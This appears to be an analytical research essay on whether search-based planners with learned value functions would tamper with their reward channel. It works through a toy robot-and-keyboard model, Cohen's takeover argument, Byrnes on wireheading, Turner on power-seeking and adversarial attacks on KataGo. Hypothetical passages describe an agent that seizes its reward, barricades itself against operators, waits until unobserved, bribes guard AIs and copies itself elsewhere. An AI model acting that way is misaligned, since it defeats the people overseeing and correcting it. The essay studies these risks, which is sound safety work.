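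Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training and tried two more. In the first new defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The resulting program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 simulations. The second used a different type of neural network, which ring attacks also beat.

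Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never build the positions that expose the mistake. Their nine-round experiment suggests that adding some of the missing positions isn't enough. The network learned from those examples but didn't learn the general rule, so changes to the ring that a human barely notices defeated the trained defence again.

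### Why search favours overestimated states

An adversary trains for a long time to find positions that its victim overestimates. A planner that chooses the highest-scoring leaf tends to find such states among its own options, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a search compares 32 leaves that are all worth 50, and each estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 52.1 on average, or about 53.2 with 1,000 leaves. Because the planner always acts on the highest estimate, it usually acts on an overestimate.

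The effect is stronger when some estimates are less reliable than others. For the robot that always returns to work, the true on-policy value five steps down the corridor is 47.5, and an estimate above 52.6 would make it start walking. If the estimate there has a standard error of 5, this happens about 16 per cent of the time. If the station had ten unfamiliar corridors with independent errors of the same size, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one looked better than staying, even though none is better for a robot with its present habits. In a real network, errors on similar corridors would probably be correlated, which would lower this figure.

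Hamrick and colleagues replaced a trained MuZero agent's usual search with breadth-first search, which expands every action instead of concentrating on those to which the policy network assigns high probability. Performance fell drastically with any amount of search. This happened even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, which left the value estimate as the only learned part of the search.

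Sokoban has five actions, so five breadth-first simulations amount to one step of lookahead. The planner looks at the state after each action and picks the action that leads to the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy network without search. Hamrick and colleagues infer that value errors are larger after actions the agent rarely takes, and breadth-first search includes all of those actions.

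The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues also compares every action, yet it plays very well. One likely reason is that Stockfish labelled every legal move in the network's training positions, including terrible ones. An agent that learns from its own behaviour has little experience of what follows the moves it avoids. These labels can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaZero's value network was trained without them and still reached an Elo rating of 1992 on its own. Comparing unfamiliar actions evidently harms performance more in some tasks than in others.

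Dong and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in their robot arms. Considering more candidate actions at each step helped at first, but going beyond a moderate number helped little and could even reduce performance. They think a larger set of candidates probably gives errors in the values and the world model more influence over the choice.

MuZero's normal search is only partly protected by averaging over many simulations and concentrating on actions that the policy network rates as likely. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new kinds of maze. With the learned model, search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply. With a perfect simulator, the gains were larger, but they levelled off well below the score of an agent trained on the new mazes and had begun to shrink by 3,125 simulations. Since the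 simulator makes no mistakes, this decline suggests errors in the value estimate and the policy network.

The learned world model adds its own errors, and He and colleagues found that these were worst for behaviour unlike the agent's own. Search still improved performance substantially throughout training in their three environments. They caution that some of this improvement may come from the value network at the leaves of the search tree, and they suspect that the model contributes little to finding better policies.

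### The unfamiliar keyboard

These systems judge states best when the states resemble the ones they trained on. An agent that has just taken control of its reward channel would usually be in a state unlike any of those. Unless it had tampered during training, it would have no experience of what reward follows, how long the reward lasts, or how people respond. Accurate value estimates for ordinary work are therefore weak evidence that the agent would accurately estimate the value of controlling its reward.

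The error could make the network undervalue the keyboard. For a robot that has always gone back to work, standing 40 steps from its station is worth 0.99^40 × 50 = 33.4. A network might extend that pattern to the keyboard, whose optimal value is 100. The form of the output can also cap the estimate. AlphaZero's estimate can't go above 1, and the chess network can't predict more than a 100 per cent chance of winning. If a designer limited the robot's estimates to the returns possible through work, from 0 to 50, even the highest estimate for the keyboard would be worth only 33.4 at the work station, and the robot would stay there because staying is worth 50.

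An underestimate like this gives less protection close to the keyboard. Suppose the robot is already there, still values the place at 33.4, and has a world model that correctly predicts a reward of 1 per step. A five-step search then scores staying at 4.9 + 0.951 × 33.4 = 36.7 and walking toward work at 33.4. The robot stays because its search now includes the reward. If the world model predicted no reward there, the search would not correct the underestimate.

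A learned value function can also overestimate. KataGo still estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent in positions it was about to lose, and nothing in its training had made it lower its estimates for unfamiliar rings. A robot could likewise give the keyboard a high value because other consoles had led to high reward, without taking into account that someone will switch it off on arrival. If it gets no reward after that, leaving for the keyboard gives it a return of 0 instead of 50. The robot would have tried to take control of its reward even though doing so reduced the return it was trained to maximize.

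Ordinary training would correct such an overestimate only after the agent had acted on it, by which time the first attempt may have done lasting damage. A system whose network no longer changes, such as the fixed copies of KataGo, gets no correction. Even if a network were as likely to undervalue tampering as to overvalue it, search favors actions with high estimated value, so among many possible ways to interfere with the reward, the planner will tend to try first one that the network overvalues.

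## When a value estimate would include the worth of controlling reward

A network may overvalue the keyboard by mistake, but it may also value it correctly. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out that control of its reward is worth having. Their argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the Hear This Idea interview. A planner with a short search can meet some of them as well as any other agent, but whether it meets the others depends on what its value estimate has learned.

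### The box and the camera

Cohen starts with a thought experiment that removes the difficulty of judging an agent's work. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on.

Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that the reward is the number in front of the camera. ("Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's computation.) The agent can get more reward only by improving the world if the distal hypothesis is true, but if the proximal one is true, it could get more by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera.

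The argument that an advanced agent would seize the camera has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
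5. If it has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would probably give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including the people who would try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first four premises imply that the agent runs the test. It holds a piece of paper in front of the camera and the reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. A cleverer test might show that the reward follows the signal in the wire behind the camera, but that would only place the source closer to the agent. No test can show that the source is the box, because every number that reaches the agent has passed through the camera and the wire.

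The last two premises imply that the agent can act on what it has learned. Cohen thinks that anything short of full control would be a poor plan, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says that an agent that took full control would outcompete people for energy and leave none for uses such as growing food.

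### What a test is worth

The robot faces the same ambiguity. Its reward may come from working or from whatever number the computer sends, and so far the computer has sent 0.5 whenever the robot worked. Let p be the probability that the robot gives to the second hypothesis. It can find out by walking to the keyboard and trying it. If the hypothesis is right, the trip is worth 66.9. If it is wrong, the robot has spent 40 steps going, one step trying and 40 steps coming back, and its return is 0.99^81 × 50 = 22.2. Going is better than working only if

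66.9p + 22.2(1 − p) > 50

which requires p to be above 62 per cent.

With a spare terminal beside the work station, the robot would lose much less reward by testing. If it can try the same thing there by giving up one step of work, a failure leaves it with a return of 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. After a success, it sets out for the keyboard one step late, for a return of 0.99 × 66.9 = 66.2. The test is then worthwhile at any p above 3 per cent.

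A longer objective horizon lowers this threshold. At γ = 0.9999, working forever is worth 5,000 and leaving is worth 9,960, so the one-step test is worthwhile if the robot assigns the second hypothesis a probability above about 1 in 10,000. At γ = 0.98 the test is useless, since the robot would stay at its station whatever the result. Cohen similarly argues that premise 4 may fail for myopic agents, because a test takes up a larger part of the time they care about.

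These thresholds also show how large a bias premise 3 has to rule out. An interviewer suggests that designers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some signal, such as a button, and that a slightly longer hypothesis would survive, namely that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. The extra length might make the hypothesis less plausible to the agent, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough such additions could make an agent ignore it. If the robot with the terminal starts from even odds, its designers have to halve the odds six times to prevent the test at γ = 0.99, and 14 times at γ = 0.9999.

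### What a short search changes

Premises 3 and 4 concern the agent's starting assumptions, its surroundings and its objective horizon. Search depth has no bearing on them.

Premise 1 fits a planner like MuZero badly because MuZero learns a single reward predictor instead of a set of rival hypotheses, not because its search is short. The distal and proximal hypotheses make the same predictions on all the training data, so training adjusts the predictor to fit both. They make different predictions about the keyboard, where the predictor's output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Such a planner has no uncertainty to resolve, and it acts as if one hypothesis were true. Accidents of training determine which one.

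Premise 2 requires a planner to take into account what it will know after a test. A one-step search can do this if the leaf state includes what the agent has found out. The robot beside the terminal needs a leaf value of about 66.9 for having tried the terminal and seen the reward change, and 50 for having tried it and seen nothing happen. The value of the test is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. Such leaf values are hard to learn because the agent needs experience of finding things out and benefiting from what it finds.

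Cohen describes a training regime that would provide this experience. An agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the early attempts to discover what earns points and the later ones to earn them. Cohen's argument applies whether designers program this behaviour or it emerges from training. But he warns that premise 2 isn't guaranteed, since he has designed an agent that violates it. MuZero's training did little to encourage the behaviour, because Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the source of the points never changed.

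Search depth matters most for premises 5 and 6. The robot only has to plan a walk down a corridor, whereas a real takeover would require a long plan that nobody has carried out. An agent with unlimited search could find that plan by simulating it, but a planner with a short search can find only the first few steps, so it needs a value estimate that rises as the plan progresses. Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover a workable scheme if one exists. For a depth-limited planner, that means assuming its value estimate is already good in situations far from its training data.

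He also doubts that his argument covers weaker agents, which could manage only a partial takeover. An agent with accurate value estimates would not attempt one, but a planner that overestimates its chances of success might.

### Five conditions for a high estimate

Cohen's agent infers the value of controlling its reward. A depth-limited planner can behave the same way without that reasoning if its value estimate is high at the right leaves of its search tree. Barring chance errors in the estimate, five conditions must hold for this to happen.

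**Training has to use the reward the robot actually receives.** If training reads rewards from the computer, the robot gets a reward of 1 per step at the keyboard, and the value estimate there rises toward 100. If training instead reads a separate record of the work done, which the robot can't alter from the keyboard, the estimate for staying there falls toward zero, whatever number the computer sends. Other changes to the training target can also remove the gain from tampering.

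**The planner must be able to represent tampered states.** A search can score only the states its world model produces. Training does not push a model like MuZero's to distinguish "at the end of the corridor" from "at the end of the corridor and in control of the reward" until control of the keyboard has affected something the model has to predict.

**Training has to provide evidence about those states.** The agent may have visited them, or they may resemble states it has visited. Cohen adds another route by comparing machine learning with evolution. Evolution can test a human trait only on people who actually live and have children, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a world model can test behaviour in imagined circumstances and improve it before those circumstances arise. If the robot's model correctly predicts a reward of 1 per step at the keyboard,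 repeated five-step searches from imagined points in the corridor can carry that value back to the work station before the robot steps toward the keyboard.

**The robot has to attribute its reward to the channel as well as the task.** While the robot works honestly, the work and the computer's signal always occur together, so the data fit either explanation of the reward.

**Tampering has to yield enough more reward than honest work to offset the delay.** With the keyboard 40 steps away and γ = 0.99, the robot would stay if work yielded 0.67 per step instead of 0.5, because staying would be worth 67 and leaving only 66.9.

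The table applies the five conditions to three kinds of system.

| Condition | AlphaZero at chess | MuZero on a video game | Robot in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training uses the reward that arrives | Yes, the recorded result | Yes, the points from the game | Yes, unless designers keep a separate record |
| The planner can represent tampered states | No | Only if the tampering affects what it observes | Yes, if its model includes the computer |
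| Training gives evidence about them | No | Only if it triggers a bug or has met a similar one | Possibly, from other machines or imagined futures |
| Credit goes to the channel | Task and channel never come apart | Not until a bug separates them | Depends on what it learns and in what order |
| Tampering pays more than the task | No, a win already has the highest value | Possibly much more | Yes, in the example |

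AlphaZero fails four of the five. Every state in its search is a chess position, and the rules of chess determine the result of each finished game. No position represents "White lost, but someone changed the record". Someone could in principle alter the file that stores the results for training. If positions of a certain kind then always came before an altered result, the value network would learn to score them highly. But AlphaZero has no known way to cause this through its chess moves.

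Cohen exempts chess from his argument, mainly because of premise 3. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it records a win". He also finds it hard to imagine what experiment an agent could run by moving pawns, other than using them to send a message to people watching.

MuZero has no built-in rules that could exclude tampering. If it triggered a bug that let a player rewrite the score, like the one in some versions of Super Mario, its reward predictor would learn to expect the extra points. The value estimate would then include them, and later searches would favor the moves that led to the bug. The algorithm treats these points exactly like points for collecting a coin. MuZero is protected in practice because most games have few such bugs and it can't learn the value of one it has never triggered.

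A robot doing useful work in the world has the least protection. Cohen argues that an agent whose job requires it to understand cameras and computers needs hardly any extra complexity to represent the hypothesis that its reward comes from one of them. If its developers start from a general model trained on other data, the robot may have learned what a reward computer is before it is deployed. In that case, it meets the second condition and partly meets the third, even if it has never used the keyboard.

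### Where the credit goes

The fourth condition is the hardest to judge from outside because it depends on how training assigns credit among things that always occur together. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies agents with learned world models and value functions, discusses this problem in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines such an agent as two parts. One makes plans to satisfy its current desires, and the other, which he calls a demon, edits those desires whenever a reward is higher or lower than expected.

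The demon doesn't understand the world, so it works by rules of thumb. For example, it might credit an unexpected reward to whatever the planning part was thinking about at the time. In a system like MuZero, the desires correspond to the value estimate and the reward predictor, and the demon corresponds to the training update.

On this account, an agent wants control of its reward channel only if the credit-assignment process has at some point given credit to the channel. Byrnes describes three factors that affect whether this happens.

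The first is timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to receive much credit. This is a reason to expect the robot not to value the signal for its own sake. It is less of a reason to expect the robot not to value using the keyboard, because standing at the keyboard and typing both come before the reward.

Byrnes calls his second consideration "finders keepers". Updates occur only when a prediction is wrong, so the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. By then candy already predicts the reward accurately, so there is no prediction error to make the person want the brain signals.

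A small calculation shows how much the order of learning matters. Let the robot predict each step's reward as

a × (1 if it is working, otherwise 0) + b × (the number the computer is sending)

The computer sends 0.5 while the robot works, so any weights a and b with a + 0.5b = 0.5 predict the rewards perfectly. If the robot learns about work first, it reaches a = 0.5, and b stays at 0 when it later becomes able to detect the computer's signal. If it learns about both together, starting from zero and using the usual method of adjusting each weight in proportion to its input, it ends with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. A robot that learned about work first therefore expects no reward from a keyboard that sends 1 per step, while one that learned about both together expects 0.2.

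Both predictions are wrong, and experience at the keyboard corrects them. The only weights that fit both places are a = 0 and b = 1, which give all the credit to the channel. A simple learning rule has thus refuted the distal hypothesis again, this time without reasoning. "Finders keepers" therefore protects a robot that stays away from the keyboard, but the protection does not last once the robot has much experience there. It is also weakest early in training, when the robot's behaviour is most random and the work has not yet received the credit.

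Byrnes's third consideration is a possible bias toward predictors that are simple functions of what the agent senses, over ones that require abstract understanding. He is unsure how this works in the brain. For the robot, the sight of its work station is a simple predictor and the idea of a computer that issues rewards is an abstract one, so the bias would favour the task. But if a screen in front of the robot showed its current reward, the simplest predictor would be the number on the screen, which is part of the channel or very close to it.

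### Weak and strong drives

Byrnes concludes that an agent might or might not want to seize a button that controls its reward, but he still thinks controlling a robot with such a button is a bad idea. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where it cares only about reward. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind. He expects the same of an agent whose updates spread credit over many things, because the reward signal would then be only one of the things it wants.

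The robot with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 has a weak drive in this sense. It expects 0.2 per step from the keyboard, which is worth 0.2 × 66.9 = 13.4 at the work station, so it keeps working. If the keyboard could send 4 per step, the robot would expect 0.8 per step, worth 53.5, and would leave. A weak drive is therefore harmless only if the available reward is small enough. A neural network might not extrapolate linearly as this formula does, but a designer would be unwise to rely on that.

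Byrnes hopes that an agent with only a weak drive to pursue reward would be easier to keep from catastrophe, because its other desires would compete with that drive. The robot's competing desire is for work. It would still choose the keyboard if the keyboard provided enough reward to outweigh that desire, even if using the keyboard were no better than work in itself.

### The fitness tracker on the paint shaker

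Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton had proposed that agents learn from rewards based on measurements of the world. An agent helping a user get fitter might be rewarded based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and one helping a user learn Spanish might be rewarded based on exam results. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements, and the combination would change over time in response to the user's satisfaction.

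Byrnes answers that the agent could raise any of these measurements in ways the user would hate. It could take the user's step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, bribe the person who runs the exam to mark it favourably, or force the user to exercise endlessly. Attaching the tracker to a shaker is tampering, because it feeds false data to a reward function that works as built. Forcing the user to exercise is closer to gaming, because the steps are real.

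In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that an agent that takes account of people's distress would change course when it began to cause distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could gain reward by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by changing them so that they show less distress. He imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights and argues that adjusting them does not help if every setting rewards some dangerous behaviour.

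Feedback trains the value estimate, but it can train it to depend on whether the robot will be caught rather than on whether the robot is taking control of its reward. Suppose the robot's operator catches it at the keyboard 99 times in 100 and cuts off all its future reward each time. If the robot can't tell in advance whether it will be caught, the keyboard is worth 1 on average instead of 100, and going there is a bad plan. If it can see that the operator is away, the correct estimate for going is again 66.9. Training on both kinds of attempt would teach the robot to wait for the operator to leave.

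Byrnes's reply also discusses agents whose learned values don't match their rewards. His example is people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, although it would strongly trigger the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction take medicines that block the drug's rewarding effect or make the drug unpleasant, which brings their reward into line with their values.

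A mismatch of this kind could be a safeguard for the robot. If its estimate for the keyboard were low, as those people's estimate is for the drug, the robot would avoid a state that would give it a lot of reward. Byrnes doesn't find this comforting, because a mismatch can just as easily favour a harmful plan, such as copying the agent to another computer, and because the people in his example do in effect alter their own reward channel.

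### Does securing the reward always add value?

Byrnes's considerations allow for an agent that has little interest in its reward channel, or that takes a modest amount of control and stops. Cohen denies that an agent that pursues its reward would stop there. When an interviewer suggests that the agent could settle for sealing off its surroundings and showing paper to the camera, Cohen asks what would happen if a comet came. He says that if the agent could raise its chance of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10^−6 to 1 − 10^−7, it would choose the actions that did so.

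The robot shows why security matters so much. Until now, nobody has taken the keyboard back. Add a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone does, after which the robot gets nothing. The keyboard is then worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3

and setting out for it from the work station is worth only 33.6, so the robot stays. Now let the robot spend its first ten steps at the keyboard building a barricade that removes the risk for good. The chance of getting through those ten steps, together with discounting, brings the value of arriving to 0.9801^10 × 100 = 81.8. Leaving is then worth 54.7, and the robot goes. Tampering on its own is a bad plan here, but tampering followed by a barricade is a good one.

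Raising the reward for honest work doesn't remove this motive. Suppose the operator gives the maximum reward of 1 per step, but at every step there is a 1 per cent chance that the rewards stop forever, perhaps because the project ends. Working is then worth 50.3. If taking the keyboard ends the risk, going there is worth 81.8 to a robot ten steps away, and it is worth more than working for any robot within 34 steps. The fifth condition therefore has to compare how secure the rewards from tampering and honest work are, as well as how large they are per step.

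Cohen's claim is too strong for very small improvements. Reducing the risk of losing a return of 100 from one in a million to one in ten million adds 0.00009 to the robot's expected return. If the robot has to leave the keyboard for one step to do this, it loses a reward of 1. The improvement is worthwhile only if the objective horizon is longer than about 1.1 million steps, or if the robot can keep collecting reward while it works on its defences.

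A learned estimate also has limited precision. Errors of 0.09, a thousand times larger than the gain from this last improvement, were enough to keep the robot at its work station forever. A planner with such an estimate could build the barricade, which has a large value, but then not consistently seek further protection. Its errors might also make it keep building long after it stopped helping. Cohen's argument is about what maximizes reward, and a learned estimate is a poor guide to that when the effects are this small.

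Some people hope that other AI systems would prevent a takeover, but Cohen expects guards that were themselves trained on reward to stand aside if offered more of it. In the robot's world, a guard that earns 0.5 per step has a return of 50 for doing its job. If the robot offers to set the guard's reward to 1 per step in exchange for standing aside, the guard's return from accepting is 100. Cohen calls this a simple choice that requires no complicated bargaining. But a guard that relies on a learned value estimate would accept only if its estimate included the gain, and whether it did would depend on the same five conditions.

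### More options and higher value

A more general argument for seeking control doesn't depend on the reward channel. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in the 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that, in many environments, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep a wide range of options open. For example, an agent has many possible futures if it stays switched on but only one if it is switched off.

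A fork in the road shows why. The left branch leads to one place and the right branch to a junction with three. Each of the four places gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent will stop at one of them. On average, going left is worth 0.5, and going right is worth 0.75 if the agent then picks the best of the three places. Going right is optimal for three quarters of the ways to distribute any four different rewards, because three of the four places are on the right. Turner and colleagues use "most" in a similar sense, by counting the ways to rearrange rewards among states.

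The calculation uses optimal values. On-policy values depend instead on what the agent actually does at the junction. If it picks one of the three places at random, or always takes the nearest, the right branch is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the left. If it picks the best place 60 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, the right branch is worth 0.65. Additional options raise a learned on-policy estimate only to the extent that the agent has learned to use them.

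Training can lead a value estimate to include the worth of controlling reward, just as AlphaZero's estimate came to include mobility once it had played chess well enough for freedom of movement to help it win. A robot that always goes back to its work station has had no comparable practice in using its freedom. Opening ten new corridors would raise its optimal value if any of them led to something good, but its on-policy value would stay at 50 because it would still go back to the station.

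The result also supports claims about tampering less than claims about avoiding shutdown. It concerns most reward functions, whereas developers choose a particular one and use it to shape the agent's behaviour. It also treats the reward as a fixed function of the state, so the keyboard is just another place with its own reward. The keyboard is valuable to the robot because the example assumes that it gives a reward of 1 per step. Under Turner's result, the robot would have a reason to want the keyboard only if controlling it opened up further possibilities.

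Turner now regrets the work, and writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking. He blames the widespread assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. He is criticizing how people apply the theorems to trained agents, and does not dispute the proofs. A theorem about optimal behaviour applies to a trained agent only to the extent that training has made the agent's behaviour optimal for its reward.

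## Whether a planner guided by learned values is aiming at reward

Turner had argued two years earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce agents that maximize reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has mostly been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that processing. If the agent later learns that a button issues its reward, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button.

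Turner accepts that some algorithms would lead an agent to the largest reward, however far away that reward was. If the agent repeatedly backed up value over every state, the value of a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world would eventually reach the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get the drug. He thinks this is irrelevant in practice, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The argument is weaker for a planner with a good world model, which can back up value from states it has simulated but never visited.

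In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and do no planning. People have disputed whether its conclusion also holds for AlphaZero.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, argued the opposite in an online exchange with Turner in 2024. His case has four steps:

1. With enough simulations, tree search expands the whole game tree and scores every line by its real result.
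2. Errors in the value network then no longer affect the choice of move.
3. The network is a cache, a store of earlier results that saves computation, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.
4. AlphaZero as a whole therefore aims at reward, and more search and training will correct whatever its network gets wrong.

Turner replied that he would agree if most of AlphaZero's optimization came from searching on the reward itself. He thinks most of it comes from the network that scores the leaves, and notes that AlphaZero plays extremely well without search. He suggests that network may have learned to favour something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces, "or something stranger".

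Gwern's evidence is that Go programs with tree search give up territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take large risks when they are behind. A program that valued territory for its own sake would do neither. But this doesn't show that search causes the behaviour. A program whose network learned only from wins and losses would choose a 95 per cent chance of winning by one point over a 90 per cent chance of winning by thirty, even if it looked only one move ahead.

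The comparison with a cache suits AlphaZero's policy network, which learns from the search, better than its value network. A 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast describes how the search in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, suggests a better action at every move for the policy network to learn from. The value network learns from game results, including losses caused by a player's own mistakes. A cache also returns exactly what the function would have computed, whereas a network can only estimate the answer for positions that have not been searched.

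### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer, which makes the disagreement easier to describe. A direct optimizer works out the best response when it meets a situation, as a tree search does. An amortized optimizer learns from many examples how to get from a problem to a solution, then applies what it has learned. The learning takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

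Direct and amortized optimizers differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would make the best possible inference from its training data about what the solution looks like. When circumstances change, a direct optimizer can also depart completely from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized one depends on how well its network generalizes. The essay concludes that direct optimizers aim at reward, while amortized ones repeat and generalize behaviour that brought reward before.

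It classes AlphaGo as a hybrid, with a core of direct optimization that relies heavily on amortization. The H-step objective shows where the two parts meet: the simulated rewards are the direct part, and the discounted leaf value is the amortized part. If the reward is the same at every step, the search sees a share of 1 − γ^H of the total return directly. With γ = 0.99, the shares are:

| Search depth | Share of the return that the search sees directly |
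|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% |
| 5 steps | 4.9% |
| 50 steps | 39.5% |
| 69 steps | 50% |
| 230 steps | 90% |

At MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, five steps cover only 1.5 per cent, and it takes 231 steps to see half.

These figures support Turner's view of where the optimization comes from, but they don't settle what the planner is aiming at. Even a small share can decide the choice, because if all the leaves have equal values, the plans differ only in the 4.9 per cent. A large amortized share is also compatible with perfect pursuit of reward, since a one-step planner with exact optimal values takes 99 per cent of its total from the estimate and still gets as much reward as any agent could. Turner therefore needs the further premise that the estimate has learned something other than reward.

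### What convergence leaves out

Gwern's first step is correct for a planner with exact rules and unlimited simulations. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,200 sequences of one move by each side, more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations can cover. The search looks further ahead only by ignoring most moves, and the network largely determines which ones it ignores.

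*Accelerating MCTS with Optimized Policies* (2026) describes an earlier result that shows how slowly the network's influence fades. As the number of simulations N grows, the share of simulations that the search gives to each move approaches the probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(a) · Q(s, a) − (C/√N) · KL(π₀ || π)

Here Q is the estimated value of each move, π₀ is the policy network's original move probabilities, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Going from 50 simulations to 800 divides the penalty for departing from π₀ by only four, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many simulations. Even without the penalty, the search would maximize Q, which still depends on the value network wherever simulated lines stop before the end of the game.

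Errors can survive very large searches, as KataGo's losses to its adversary showed. They also occur in much simpler games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game of biting squares off a chocolate bar. Compared with the known theory of perfect play for each game, AlphaZero played strongly but not perfectly.

Gwern's fourth step depends on search and also on training, which he expects to correct the network, so it applies to a system that keeps learning. If the network no longer changes, only search can correct the planner.

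### Changing the reward after training

One could test the two positions by changing the reward after training, leaving the value estimate unchanged, and seeing which reward the planner follows. Turner and Gwern didn't discuss this test, but their positions suggest different results. If the planner is pursuing something that correlated with reward during training, its behaviour should stay the same. If it is aiming at reward, its behaviour should change once the search can take the new reward into account.

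Suppose the robot has learned the optimal values, so it is ready to walk to the keyboard. Someone then disconnects the keyboard, so it no longer gives reward. The robot's world model predicts this correctly, but nobody retrains the value estimate. Staying at the work station is now best, with a return of 50.

The robot still leaves when it searches up to 40 steps ahead. Its simulated plans end at or before the keyboard, so none includes an unrewarded step there, and walking still scores 66.9. When the robot arrives, a five-step search gives staying a score of 0.951 × 100 = 95.1, because the leaf still has its old value. The robot stays there permanently and receives no reward.

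At 41 steps the robot's behaviour changes. Leaving at once would now include one unrewarded step at the keyboard and score 66.2, while working for one step and then leaving scores 66.7. The robot works for one step, searches again and makes the same choice, so it never leaves. Every plan it makes still ends at the keyboard, which suggests that it is still pursuing the old reward, even though it behaves as if it were following the new one. If it carried out whole plans instead of replanning, it would work for one step and then walk to the disconnected keyboard.

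Suppose instead that the robot trained while the keyboard gave no reward, and someone then connected it so that it gives 1 per step. The robot's estimates reflect only the value of walking back to work, so it must search 137 steps ahead before it will leave for the keyboard. If it is already at the keyboard, a one-step search is enough to make it stay.

| Change after training | Where the robot starts | Search depth needed to follow the new reward | Rounds of retraining that make a five-step search enough |
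|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard stops giving reward | Work station | 41 | 8 |
| Keyboard stops giving reward | Keyboard | 81 | 16 |
| Keyboard starts giving reward | Work station | 137 | 27 |
| Keyboard starts giving reward | Keyboard | 1 | 0 |

*(The robot stays where it is if two plans tie. Each round of retraining replaces the estimate for every state with the best score from a five-step search.)*

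The 81 steps in the second row allow for 40 steps back to work, one step of work and 40 steps to return to the keyboard, where the old estimate is highest.

This planner therefore has no single search depth at which it begins to aim at reward. It responds to a change near its position even with a very short search, but can miss a distant one with a search of a hundred steps. Turner's prediction holds when the search is shallow and the change is distant. The last column supports Gwern's claim that learning corrects the estimate, but only on the assumption that training covers every state, including the state at a newly connected keyboard, which the robot may never visit.

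### Changed rewards in real systems

Psychologists use a similar test to separate habits from goal-directed behaviour. They make an outcome less valuable and see whether the person or animal still acts to get it. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, an article on intentional action, habitual actions don't change when the outcome is devalued. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* adds that habits need less computation than goal-directed behaviour, which is also the main advantage of amortization.

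In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) drew on related work in neuroscience to build a test for learning algorithms. They trained each agent in an environment with two goals, one giving a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. They then cut the larger reward to 1 and let the agent experience this change only while confined near that goal. Finally, they started the agent midway between the goals to see how soon it would switch to the other one.

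On a small grid, a planner that recalculated the value of every state from its learned model switched to the new reward immediately. A planner with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current state lost the equivalent of about 1,700 training steps to going the wrong way. Q-learning, which has no model, lost about 39,500. Having information about the new reward wasn't enough for an immediate switch, because the agent also had to update the values of states leading back from the reward to the one where it chose its direction.

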